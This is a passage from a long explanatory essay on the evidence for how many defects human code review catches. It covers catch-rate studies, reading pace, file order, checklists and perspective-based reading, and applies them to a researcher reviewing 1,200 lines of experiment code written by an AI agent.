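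Other widely repeated figures come from Capers Jones, a consultant who collected defect counts from many companies. According to the blog post *The best ways to find bugs in your code*, he reported that the best single method removes 68 percent of defects and that four methods together remove 99 percent. The 99 percent therefore describes everything a company does to a program before release, so one reviewer can't be expected to match it.

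The Entropic Thoughts blog article *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* cites a 2003 book for the claim that review finds an additional 60 percent of defects and takes 15 percent more time. This could mean 60 percent of the defects present or 60 percent more than a team would have found without review. If a team would have found 40 of 100 defects without review, then review accounts for 60 defects under the first reading and 24 under the second.

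Catch rates are simpler to calculate in the experiments, because everyone worked on the same program with the same list of faults. The lists still involve some judgement. Basili and Selby took most of the formatter's faults from a published article and left out the more controversial ones. If experimenters overlooked any faults, those are missing from the lists too, and the true catch rates were somewhat lower than the reported ones.

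### Evidence from everyday review

People often misread two results from studies of ordinary review at work as catch rates.

Mäntylä and Lassenius found that 75 percent of the issues reviewers identified did not affect visible function. The study did not count the bugs reviewers missed, so this figure does not show that review catches only a quarter of bugs. The remaining quarter of the issues was still substantial, at about 190 findings, or roughly six for each of the 32 reviews.

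The other comes from Microsoft. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, close to the 14 percent that Bacchelli and Bird had found at the same company. Entropic Thoughts objects that this share has no bearing on how many defects reviewers detect.

The objection is correct, but the article overstates it slightly. It argues that with an average of four comments per review, more than half of the reviews would have contained a comment about a defect. Four comments, each with a 15 percent chance of being about a defect, give an average of 0.6 such comments per review, but some reviews will have two or three of them and others none. If every review has exactly four comments and the comments are independent, 48 percent of reviews contain at least one about a defect.

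A less quoted result from the same Microsoft paper is more relevant to the researcher, who is seeing all of the agent's code for the first time. When reviewers had never seen a part of the code before, the developers who wrote it judged 33 percent of the reviewers' comments useful. By the third time they reviewed that part, the figure was 67 percent. A developer's opinion of a comment is a poor substitute for a catch rate, but the result suggests that familiarity with the code matters a great deal.

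Another kind of field study tests whether code that received less review later has more defects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases from three open-source projects: Qt, an application framework, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a directory of files), they measured the proportion of changes that received review and how actively reviewers took part. They then counted the defects fixed in the six months after the release. Their statistical models controlled for other known predictors of defects, such as the component's size, complexity, earlier defects, amount of recent change and number of authors.

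Components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects, as estimated by the models, and components where reviewers had participated little had up to five. Coverage had significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. This may be partly because coverage varied little, since reviewers had looked at more than 95 percent of the changes in three of the releases. Participation matters more for the researcher's case because it distinguishes reviewers who engaged with a change from those who simply approved it.

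These correlations have other possible explanations. A team in a hurry may both write worse code and review it less, and the models can't fully correct for that. The defect counts also rely on somebody noticing a fault and recording the fix. The study therefore supports the view that attentive review prevents some defects from reaching users, but it doesn't estimate what share, so that estimate has to come from the experiments.

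### The chance that no defect remains

If experiment code contains an average of two result-changing defects, a reviewer with a 50 percent chance of catching each one has a 37 percent chance of leaving none. The same calculation works for any average *m* and any catch rate *p*. It assumes that the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable if many lines each have a small, independent chance of containing one. It also assumes that the reviewer catches each defect independently of the others and that every repair is correct.

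An experiment contains exactly *n* defects with probability e^(−m) × mⁿ ÷ n!, and she catches all *n* of them with probability pⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible *n* gives

P(no defect remains) = Σ e^(−m) × (mp)ⁿ ÷ n! = e^(−m) × e^(mp) = e^(−m(1 − p))

The exponent is simply the average number of defects that she misses.

| Average defects at the start (*m*) | No review | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
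|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 61% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 | 14% | 25% | 37% | 45% | 67% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 14% | 20% | 45% |

Assuming an average of two defects per experiment, a reviewer who catches 54 percent of defects, the average Basili and Selby measured, has a 40 percent chance of leaving none behind. The chance is 22 percent for a reviewer one standard deviation below that average and 71 percent for a reviewer one standard deviation above it. It is 24 percent for a reviewer who catches 28 percent of defects, as professionals did on the database program. To have a 95 percent chance of leaving none behind, a reviewer would have to catch more than 97 percent of defects, and no group in these review experiments averaged close to that.

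The table also shows that halving the initial number of defects has exactly the same effect as halving the share that the reader misses. Nobody has measured *m* for experiments written by agents, so the table's rows are as uncertain as its columns.

### When some errors are harder to find

Defects certainly differ in how easy they are to catch, although the formula assumes they don't. It still holds, with *p* as the average catch rate, if each defect's difficulty is random and independent of the others'. Suppose half of all result-changing defects are easy, with a 90 percent chance of being caught, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. The average catch rate is 50 percent, and the chance that none of these defects remains is still 37 percent.

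With a mixture of easy and hard defects, an average of one defect per experiment still remains after the first reading, but nine out of ten of the remaining defects are hard ones. A second reading therefore helps less than the average catch rate suggests. If every defect had a 50 percent chance of being caught, an equally good, independent second reading would raise the chance of a defect-free experiment from 37 to 61 percent. With the mixture, it raises the chance only to 44 percent.

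The bigger problem is that the average depends on which defects are counted. The experimenters included misspelt messages and lists of the wrong length, but the researcher cares only about errors that could overturn her conclusion while the output looks normal. If nearly all of those are hard to catch, with a catch rate of 10 percent, the chance that none remains after review is 17 percent, barely above the 14 percent without review. No experiment in the table measured the catch rate for such errors alone.

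Defects may also come in groups. Basili and Selby distinguish between an error, which is a programmer's misunderstanding, and the faults in the code, because one error can cause several faults. If the agent misunderstands what counts as a test question, for example, it may get the data split, the scoring and the final table wrong. For a given average number of defects, grouping means that more experiments have none and the rest have several. It can also make the reader's job easier, as it seems to have done in the list functions, because finding one defect leads to the others.

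The researcher does not know whether this particular program is a good one or a bad one, and the number of defects she finds is evidence about that. The simple model leaves this evidence out, so the number she finds does not change how many she should expect to remain. Somebody who finds no defects and somebody who finds three have the same 37 percent chance of a clean experiment, because the model takes the average of two defects as known.

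Suppose half of all agent-written experiments come from careful runs, which average one defect, and half from careless runs, which average three. A reviewer catches 50 percent of defects. If she finds none, the program probably came from a careful run, and the chance that no defect remains is 50 percent. If she finds two and repairs both, the program probably came from a careless run, and the chance is only 31 percent. Finding two defects should therefore make her more suspicious of the rest of the program, even after she has repaired them.

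## How much code to read at once, and how fast

Most participants in those experiments had about three hours for a program of at most a few hundred lines. The researcher has 1,200 lines and no time limit, so she has to choose a pace and decide when to stop for the day. The usual advice is to read at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for up to 60 to 90 minutes. The Cisco study popularized these numbers, but its evidence for them is much weaker than their precision suggests.

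### Where the usual advice comes from

SmartBear, which sells review software, ran the study with the Cisco group that made MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing product. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers worked in San Jose, Boulder, Hyderabad and Budapest, and that the code they reviewed was production code. The reviewers used SmartBear's own tool, which recorded the length of each change, the hours people spent on it and the defects they logged. According to AgileConnection, the data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, so at least some reviews were far larger than the limit that came out of the study.

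Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the defect log was unreliable, so the investigators picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. Reviewers had found no defects in 61 percent of them. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines.

The size limit is based on a graph in which the number of defects found per 1,000 lines drops steeply once a change exceeds 200 lines. AgileConnection concludes that reviewers do worse when they have more code to read. But that number also depends on how many defects the code had to begin with, and large changes may well have fewer per line, since a 2,000-line change may only rename a function or add a generated file, while a 50-line change may be a difficult repair.

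Part of the pattern also arises because density is the number of defects divided by the number of lines. One defect in a 20-line change is a density of 50 defects per 1,000 lines, while one defect in a 1,000-line change is a density of 1. Short changes will therefore nearly always have the highest densities, even if reviewers read everything equally well.

Two other results from the study fit poorly with the idea that large changes overwhelm reviewers. In Conley's summary, reading rate had no clear relation to the size of the change, and reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour. Defect density is defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, so if neither of those depends on size, density shouldn't either. But the claim of a constant rate is weak, because it is based on 94 percent of reviews having fewer than 20 defects an hour, a limit that is easy to stay under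 when most reviews find none.

The evidence on speed is somewhat better. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. But at least 61 percent of all the sampled reviews must have been below average, because they found nothing, so the difference is smaller than the 87 percent figure alone suggests. Finding defects could also be what slows reviewers down, since they stop to think about each defect and write a comment.

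AgileConnection's one-hour limit on reading doesn't follow from the two limits it is derived from, 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. Together, those make an hour the shortest acceptable time for 400 lines, and somebody reading 200 lines an hour would need two. The article also appeals to many other studies without naming them. Conley does report that the full chapter describes a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour, but reviewers chose how long to read and may have spent the extra time on different code.

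SmartBear had an obvious interest in showing that light, tool-based review works. It reported that Cisco's reviewers found defects seven times as fast as the average in four studies of traditional inspections, although no one at Cisco had inspected the same code the traditional way for comparison. SmartBear had less to gain from recommending a limit of 200 lines rather than 400, so bias is a smaller worry for that advice than the measure itself. Later versions of the advice make stronger claims. SmartBear promotes a white paper by claiming that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. Some versions include a promise that reviewers who follow the rules will find 70 to 90 percent of the defects. The Cisco study can't have shown this, because it had no count of the defects that reviewers missed.

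Similar but stricter rules existed long before the Cisco study. Fagan set a slower reading rate in 1976, and Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* describes Fagan's procedure as suitable for up to 250 lines. Slides from 2008 published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, call about 200 lines an hour a classic guideline.

### Evidence on reading rate

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses a better measure of success, the approximate share of each program's defects that review caught. Its data come from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which engineers write a series of small programs and log their time and their defects. The log includes defects they find later in testing, which gives an approximate total for each program.

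A study of two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, found that reading rate significantly affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after adjusting for each developer's ability. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs.

This is still an association, because the developers chose their own speed. Someone who reads slowly on a given day may also be less tired or more interested. But the adjustment for ability makes it much less likely that the association arose because good programmers read slowly and would have found the defects at any speed.

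The larger problem for the researcher is that these developers reviewed their own programs. An author already knows what each part is for, but the researcher has to work it out and so probably needs at least as much time per line. An author is also likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused a defect, so someone else might catch more at the same speed. The study gives good reason to read slowly, but 200 lines an hour may not be the right rate for a reader who didn't write the code.

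### Size and working memory

A controlled experiment avoids some of the Cisco study's problems because the experimenters know which defects are present. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli reported one such experiment in 2019, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes to a text editor, with instructions to look only for errors that affected correctness.

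| | Files | Lines shown | Defects | Defects that involve several parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 2 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Large change A | 7 | 490 | 9 | 2 |
| Large change B | 7 | 233 | 10 | 3 |

The last column counts *delocalized defects*, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The small change, which let users rearrange columns in a file list, contained one. It defined a function that takes a column's old position and then its new one, but code elsewhere in the program passed the new position first. Each piece of code looks fine on its own, so a reader has to compare them to see the defect.

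Baum and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing how often reviewers found the same type of error, two swapped inputs, in a small and a large change. Reviewers were significantly more likely to find it in the small one. Every participant read both sizes, so differences between people can't explain the result. But the small change always came first, when reviewers were freshest, and the swaps were in different pieces of code, one of which may have been easier to understand. The experiment therefore supports an effect of size more directly than the Cisco data do, but it doesn't completely rule out the effects of order and the particular code.

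Forty-five of the participants also took a working memory test, in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects. Baum and colleagues call this association moderate, and they found almost none for other defects. Researchers can't randomly assign working memory, so a related trait, such as general reasoning ability, could be responsible. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a reader needs to remember little to notice a wrong comparison on one line but has to remember an earlier definition to notice a swapped input.

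The team also tested whether it helps to show related parts of a change next to each other. Participants read the large changes either in that order or in one that scattered the related parts. The results slightly favoured keeping related parts together, but the study had too few participants to settle the question.

Working at their own pace, these reviewers took a median of 84 minutes to review the three changes. That is about 540 lines an hour, which is faster than even the Cisco study recommends.

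### Files that come last

GitHub and similar tools list the files in a change alphabetically. In an earlier study summarized in slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers started with the first file in more than half of the reviews, and almost 40 percent of their moves between files were to the next one on the list. If reviewers' attention fades as they go, a file's name could affect whether they notice its defects.

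Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested this with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of five files, 44 to 63 lines long, and nobody told them that it contained two planted defects. One was a discount rule that left out customers at level 2, contrary to the comment above it. The other was a missing `break` statement, which added a second shipping surcharge to British orders. The team randomly assigned participants to see one defect in the first file and the other in the last, or the reverse.

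| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 points (6 to 43) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 points (−10 to 28) |

The confidence intervals come from a simple calculation on the published counts. The effect on the discount rule is large and statistically significant. The effect on the missing `break` could be zero or as large as the effect on the discount rule, so the experiment doesn't show that position matters only for some defects.

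Because the team assigned the order at random, this is the best evidence in this area that something other than the code affects what reviewers find. It doesn't show why. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have become tired or bored, or felt that they had done enough. Most said afterwards that position had made no difference to whether they found the defects.

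The whole change was only about 250 lines, well under the 400-line limit, so a reader who follows the usual advice can still pay too little attention to the end of what she reads. Suppose the agent's code contained two result-changing defects, each as hard to find as the discount rule, and finding one didn't affect the researcher's chance of finding the other. She would have a 37 percent chance of finding both if they were in the part she read first, and 13 percent if they were in the part she read last.

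Fregnan and colleagues describe the effect as 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect, where odds are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. Others have repeated this figure loosely. For example, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites it as showing that bugs in the first file were 64 percent more likely to be found, without mentioning that it applies to only one of the two defects.

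In their own study, they looked for a similar effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in position 1 had a missed bug, as did 61.5 percent in position 30. The correlation between position and missed bugs was tiny, at 0.02.

This neither confirms nor contradicts the experiment. The team recognised bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in the developers' descriptions, and a later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change. A measure that labels more than half of all files as faulty will make any real difference harder to detect. Only large pull requests have a file in position 30, and alphabetical order tends to group files of the same kind, so files in different positions also differ in other ways.

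In the same data, the share of files with a missed bug fell and then rose again as pull requests grew. It was more than 60 percent in pull requests with two or three files, 35 percent in those with ten, and over 59 percent in those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. But they measured size in files, not lines, and a few unusual projects could easily have caused such a deep dip around one size. This evidence is too weak to justify aiming for ten files.

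### Splitting a change in two

If large changes are harder to review, splitting them should help. *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 professional developers and students. They reviewed a change to a small arcade game, about 100 lines across seven files, that contained three planted defects. The change added behaviour for one enemy and reorganised the code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received them as separate pull requests. The team assigned people to the groups at random, after balancing them for experience.

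| | One pull request | Two pull requests | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

People didn't find more defects when the change was split, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a substantial harm. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 26 percentage points to a gain of 12.

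The drop in false alarms is the only statistically significant result, and it is not very robust, because the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. A standard adjustment for just the first three outcomes in the table would have made it non-significant. The drop is still plausible. For example, one reviewer of the combined change wanted to remove a method because only one class seemed to use it, but other classes used it too.

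The experiment provides little evidence about dividing a program of 1,200 lines. A reader can get through 100 lines in a quarter of an hour even undivided, but the researcher can't read all 1,200 lines of the agent's code in one sitting. The experiment also tested code divided by purpose. Dividing a program into equal lengths might work less well, because a cut could separate lines that make sense only together.

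### Fatigue, workload and rare errors

People use "fatigue" to mean several problems, each with a different remedy. One is that a reader gets worse at finding defects during a single session. The results on file position are consistent with this, and a break or a change of order might help. But none of these experiments tracked readers' catch rate over a four-hour session. The limit of 60 to 90 minutes, like Fagan's two-hour limit, rests mainly on practitioners' observations.

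A reader may also get worse over a day or week of reviews, even if each one is short. This matters more as agents write more of the code people must check, but none of these experiments measured it. Baum and colleagues asked participants how tired they were and how many hours they had already worked, but only to control for other influences on the results. Bacchelli's slides cite a 2019 survey in which about 70 percent of developers spent two to eight hours a week on review, so four hours on one experiment could take up a developer's whole reviewing time for the week. Fagan's limit of two sessions a day is the closest to guidance on this, and it too comes from experience.

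Even a well-rested reader can be more likely to miss things that seldom occur. In a study of visual search, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and about 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. People tend to give up sooner when they seldom find anything.

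Some of these misses may come from answering too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, the effect of rarity largely disappeared in their task. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the effect persisted in harder searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. A code reviewer can reread a line, which should help, but only if something makes her suspect she missed an error.

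It isn't clear how far this applies to code, because finding a defect depends on understanding what the code does, while someone searching a picture usually knows what the target looks like. None of the code review experiments described here deliberately varied how common defects were, and all of them made defects much more common than the researcher should expect. The study by Fregnan and colleagues had about eight per 1,000 lines, the one by di Biase and colleagues had about 30, and the changes that Baum and colleagues used had between 18 and 97. Two result-changing defects in 1,200 lines is fewer than two per 1,000. If rarity affects code readers as it does people searching pictures, these experiments overstate the catch rate for the errors that matter most to her.

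The reviewer will find plenty of other defects in the meantime, such as unused variables and unclear names. We can't tell from the experiments whether these keep her alert or convince her that she is finding what there is to find.

### Reading the agent's 1,200 lines

A reading rate translates directly into a number of sessions. The table assumes that no session lasts longer than 90 minutes.

| Lines an hour | Where the rate comes from | Time for 1,200 lines | Sessions |
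|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Fagan's rate for preparation | 9.6 hours | 7 |
| 200 | Kemerer and Paulk | 6 hours | 4 |
| 300 | Lower end of the Cisco advice | 4 hours | 3 |
| 500 | Upper end of the Cisco advice | 2.4 hours | 2 |

Three 80-minute sessions, covering 400 lines each, are a reasonable minimum. Basili and Selby's participants averaged roughly 45 to 110 lines an hour, depending on the program, and those who read the code found only 54 percent of the faults. At 300 lines an hour, the researcher would be reading about three to seven times as fast, so she shouldn't assume that she will find as large a share. She can spend less time on lines that read command-line options or print progress messages, and more on lines that split the data or compute a score.

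Experiment code can be split into three sessions: one for the code that loads and splits the data, one for the code that trains the models, and one for the code that scores them and prints the table. If each part is about 400 lines long, this fits the schedule and keeps related lines together. It also follows the order in which the program runs, so the reviewer will know what is in the test set before she reads the code that uses it. Alphabetical order might put `evaluate.py` before `train.py`. Separate sessions, preferably with a long break between them or on different days, also keep her from reaching the scoring code at the end of four hours of reading.

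Most of the silent errors sketched earlier lie within one of these parts. She can find the rewording before the split and the made-up data in the data code, the unequal tuning in the training code, and the skipped replies in the scoring code. But some errors lie across the cuts, and dividing the reading makes those harder to find. In this invented example, each part comes from a different file:

```python
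# data.py
train, held_out = split(questions)

# train.py
best = max(checkpoints, key=lambda c: score(c, held_out))

# evaluate.py
print("accuracy:", score(best, held_out))
```

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. It is normal to choose the best checkpoint using data the model hasn't trained on, and to report a score on such data. The error is that the program uses the same questions for both, which makes the score too high. If one method saves more checkpoints than the other, it gets more chances at a lucky score, so the error can change which method wins.

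Other errors of this type include a learning rate that the settings file specifies but the training function ignores, and a plotting script that draws fixed numbers instead of the results the program computed. To catch either one, the researcher would have to remember on Wednesday what a variable meant on Monday. Baum and colleagues' results suggest that memory matters most for such errors, so she should keep notes. At the end of each session, she can write down which questions each data variable contains, which settings the code actually uses, and what each part assumes about the others.

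Skimming all 1,200 lines before the first session may also help. Di Biase and colleagues describe two eye-tracking studies in which people who spent longer on a first pass through the whole program found defects faster once they looked at the details. Those people chose how long to skim, so skimming may not have caused the difference, but a first pass takes little time and shows her which parts depend on each other.

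After the three sessions, she should spend another half hour following a few things through the whole program. For example, she can search for every use of `held_out` and trace one test question from the data file to the final table, then do the same with the learning rate. In the example above, searching for `held_out` would show her all three lines at once.

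## How to read: checklists, tests first and assigned perspectives

A reviewer can read the agent's 1,200 lines once in three 80-minute sessions. She can go from top to bottom and hope to notice mistakes, or she can follow a procedure. Several trials have compared such procedures, and the one that took the least effort, a single instruction about what to look for, produced the largest improvement.

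### What the reader does

In unguided reading, the reviewer gets the code but no advice on how to read it. She decides from experience where to slow down and what to question.

A checklist gives the reviewer questions to answer as she reads, usually with yes or no. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports a trial, described below, that used a one-page checklist of 27 questions. The questions were grouped by the places where problems tend to occur, such as comparisons and interfaces. One was whether the code reads any variable that has no value yet.

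Stepwise abstraction, which Basili and Selby taught their readers, requires a reviewer to write down what each block of code computes. For code that rewords 2,000 questions before splitting them, she might note that `copies` holds 10,000 items, five versions of each question, that the shuffle mixes them, and that `train` gets 8,000 of them and `test` gets the rest. Combining these notes, she would see that most test questions also appear in the training data in other words, which is a leak because she wanted to test on unseen questions.

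In perspective-based reading, the reviewer takes the role of someone with an interest in the code and does part of that person's work. Her instructions describe the role, list step by step what to extract from the code, and end with a few questions. A reviewer in the role of tester invents inputs for each function, works through it by hand, and compares the result with the specification. For the scoring loop that skips unreadable replies, she might choose one correct reply, one wrong reply and one unreadable reply. The accuracy should be one third, but the loop gives one half.

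A reviewer can also read as the program's user or its maintainer. For an experiment, a useful role might be a supporter of the baseline, who would want to know how many learning rates were tried for each method.

A reviewer can read the tests before the code. Tests are short programs that run parts of the code and compare the output with expected values. They show what the author meant the code to do, which helps when there is no written specification.

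### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that signed users up for a web service. The code had two security flaws. When a database query failed, it wrote the user's password to a log file in readable form. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also had a checklist.

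| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61 percent for the last figure, but its own count is 28 of 41, which is 68 percent.)

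Across both flaws, the probability of finding one rose from 12 percent without instructions to 54 percent in the three instructed groups, about four and a half times as high. The abstract describes this as an eightfold increase in probability, but eight is the ratio of the odds.

Many of the uninstructed reviewers had been focusing on things other than security. One reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". A researcher who comments mostly on variable names may be making the same mistake.

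The effect may be smaller in routine work. People who are told in an experiment to look for security problems can guess that the code contains some, whereas an instruction that comes with every review may soon have less effect. More than two thirds of those who opened the experiment left before finishing it. The trial also can't show whether people who look for security flaws miss more defects of other kinds, because the team had tried to remove every other problem from the code.

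Still, the researcher can give herself a similar instruction without extra work, to look for errors that could change which method scores best. I am inferring that this would work as well for experiment code as it did for security.

### Assigned perspectives at Bosch

Laitenberger and colleagues compared assigned perspectives with a 27-item checklist in 1998, during training courses for 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. They ran the comparison three times, with 20 developers each time. Every developer read one piece of the company's C code with the checklist and another from an assigned perspective. Half of the groups started with the checklist and half with the perspective. The pieces were 375 to 915 lines long and each contained eight to 16 known defects, most of which a developer at the company had planted. There was no time limit.

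Laitenberger and colleagues then pooled the defects found by pairs of readers. In pairs using perspectives, one reader was the tester and the other was a "code analyst", who wrote down what each function did, much as in stepwise abstraction. In pairs using the checklist, both readers had the same questions. Pairs found on average between 58 and 78 percent of the defects, depending on the run and the method. The differences in the table below come from the published effect sizes.

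| Run | Advantage of perspectives, in share of defects found | One-sided *p*-value | Minutes per reader with checklist | Minutes per reader with perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 points | 0.007 | 115 | 146 |
| Second | 9 points | 0.10 | 119 | 133 |
| Third | 15 points | 0.02 | 168 | 151 |

Readers assigned perspectives did better in all three runs. The paper gives a combined *p*-value of 0.000016, which appears to be a miscalculation. That value corresponds to two degrees of freedom, but the test the paper describes has six, which gives about 0.001 and still supports the conclusion. The same correction weakens the paper's finding that perspective readers also spent less reading time per defect, raising its *p*-value from 0.001 to about 0.035.

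The trial measured pairs, which is the main difficulty in applying its result to a researcher who reads alone. The perspective readers had more detailed instructions, but the two members of each pair also did different work, so they were less likely to find the same defects. A single reader benefits only from the more detailed instructions. Laitenberger and colleagues cite a NASA experiment in which individuals who used perspectives found more defects than colleagues who used NASA's own method, but only in some documents, and those were requirements documents, not code. The researcher could take both roles in turn, but she would have to read the code twice.

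The trial had no unguided readers because Bosch would have had to pay for their time. It therefore can't show that either method is better than unguided reading. Laitenberger had also been on the team that introduced perspective-based reading, and the experimenters decided which unexpected findings counted as real defects.

Of the 60 participants, 34 found the checklist the easiest method and only 11 chose perspectives. But participants tended to report that they understood the code better after reading it from a perspective. That is an advantage when reviewing agent-written code, since The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding* warns that agents make it too easy for researchers to produce code they don't understand.

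### Why the results on checklists conflict

Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individuals found 53 percent of the faults on average, almost exactly the same share as Basili and Selby's readers. The number of faults they found per hour varied tenfold, which makes a modest benefit from a checklist hard to detect.

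Braz and colleagues describe earlier trials whose results also conflict. In one, students with a checklist found more defects than unguided students and raised half as many false alarms. Three others, including two on requirements documents, found no significant difference.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the comparison groups did. In the security trial, 46 percent of people with the 22-item checklist found the logged password, against 3 percent of people with no instructions. But people who got the instruction without the checklist did just as well as those who had it, so the benefit seems to have come from knowing what kind of flaw to look for. A checklist can therefore look more effective when it is tested against unguided reading than when it is tested against readers who already have a goal.

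The questions on a checklist also matter. Many on the Bosch checklist were general questions about C, and the first was whether the code declares every variable before using it. A compiler (the program that turns C into something the computer can run) reports that error, and the people who planted the defects had instructions to avoid anything a compiler would catch. Readers therefore spent some of their time on questions that could not lead them to a planted defect.

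Relevant questions may not be enough. The seven-item security checklist contained only questions that applied to the code, but brought no significant improvement. The trial was too small to settle this, because a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the checklist's effect on finding the MD5 flaw runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 28. Readers also need to know enough to answer the questions. Among the people who had instructions but no checklist, seven who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Asking such a reader whether the program protects passwords adequately would not help much.

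Laitenberger and colleagues make the related criticism that checklists rarely explain how to answer their questions and don't require the reader to record any work. This suggests replacing questions like "Is the metric correct?", which is easy to answer yes without checking, with ones like "How many test questions enter the average for each method?", which the researcher has to trace the code to answer. In the invented example with unreadable replies, she would write down 1,000 for one method and 800 for the other, and see the error.

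### Reading the tests first

In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had 92 developers review one or two changes to JPacman, an open-source program. The changes contained bugs and maintainability defects, most of them planted, in both the program and its tests. Some reviewers saw the tests first and others saw the program first, and both groups could switch between the two. A third group saw only the program.

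| | Tests first | Program first | Program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the program | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability defects found in the program | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability defects found in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who began with the tests found more than twice as many bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many maintainability defects in the program. These are the only statistically significant differences in the table, and they fit the file-position experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which people did better on what they read first. Reading the tests first did not help reviewers find more bugs in the program, although these reviews were so short that a slower reader might benefit more.

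For a script that produces one table, the loss hardly matters. The gain matters only if she plans to rely on the agent's tests as evidence that the code works. If she does, she should read them early, because a test that expects the wrong answer will pass when the code is wrong in the same way.

Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 other developers, of whom only 5 percent always started with the tests. Some said tests were too badly written to help them understand the code. Six said they read the tests first when the code was unfamiliar. The agent's code is unfamiliar to the researcher, so the tests may help her understand what the agent was trying to do, although the trial gives no reason to expect that reading them first will help her catch more defects.

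### Published guidance for scientific code

*Ten simple rules for scientific code review* (Rokem, 2024) recommends reviewing code in several passes. The reviewer first runs the code and tries to reproduce the results. She then reads all the code to understand its purpose and how other programs would call it, and restates in a few sentences what she thinks the author intended. Later passes cover the design, the mathematics, the speed, and finally names, comments and typos. In Rokem's experience, checking how mathematical ideas were turned into code is one of the hardest parts of a review, and mistakes there are common.

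This order makes sense for software that other scientists will use, where a change to the overall design can make comments on the details pointless. For an experiment that will run once, the design matters less, and reviewers should check the mathematics sooner. Rokem says reviewers should consider whether code is a "one-off" but gives a single order for both cases.

The article cites evidence that code review in general is useful, including the study of open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, but it doesn't report a trial of the review order it proposes.

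*Software development skills for health data researchers* recommends that the author and reviewer agree beforehand on whether the review includes running the code. *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research* suggests including plots of the data before and after preprocessing to make review easier. The researcher could ask the agent for these plots along with its code and logs.

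### A reading order for experiment code

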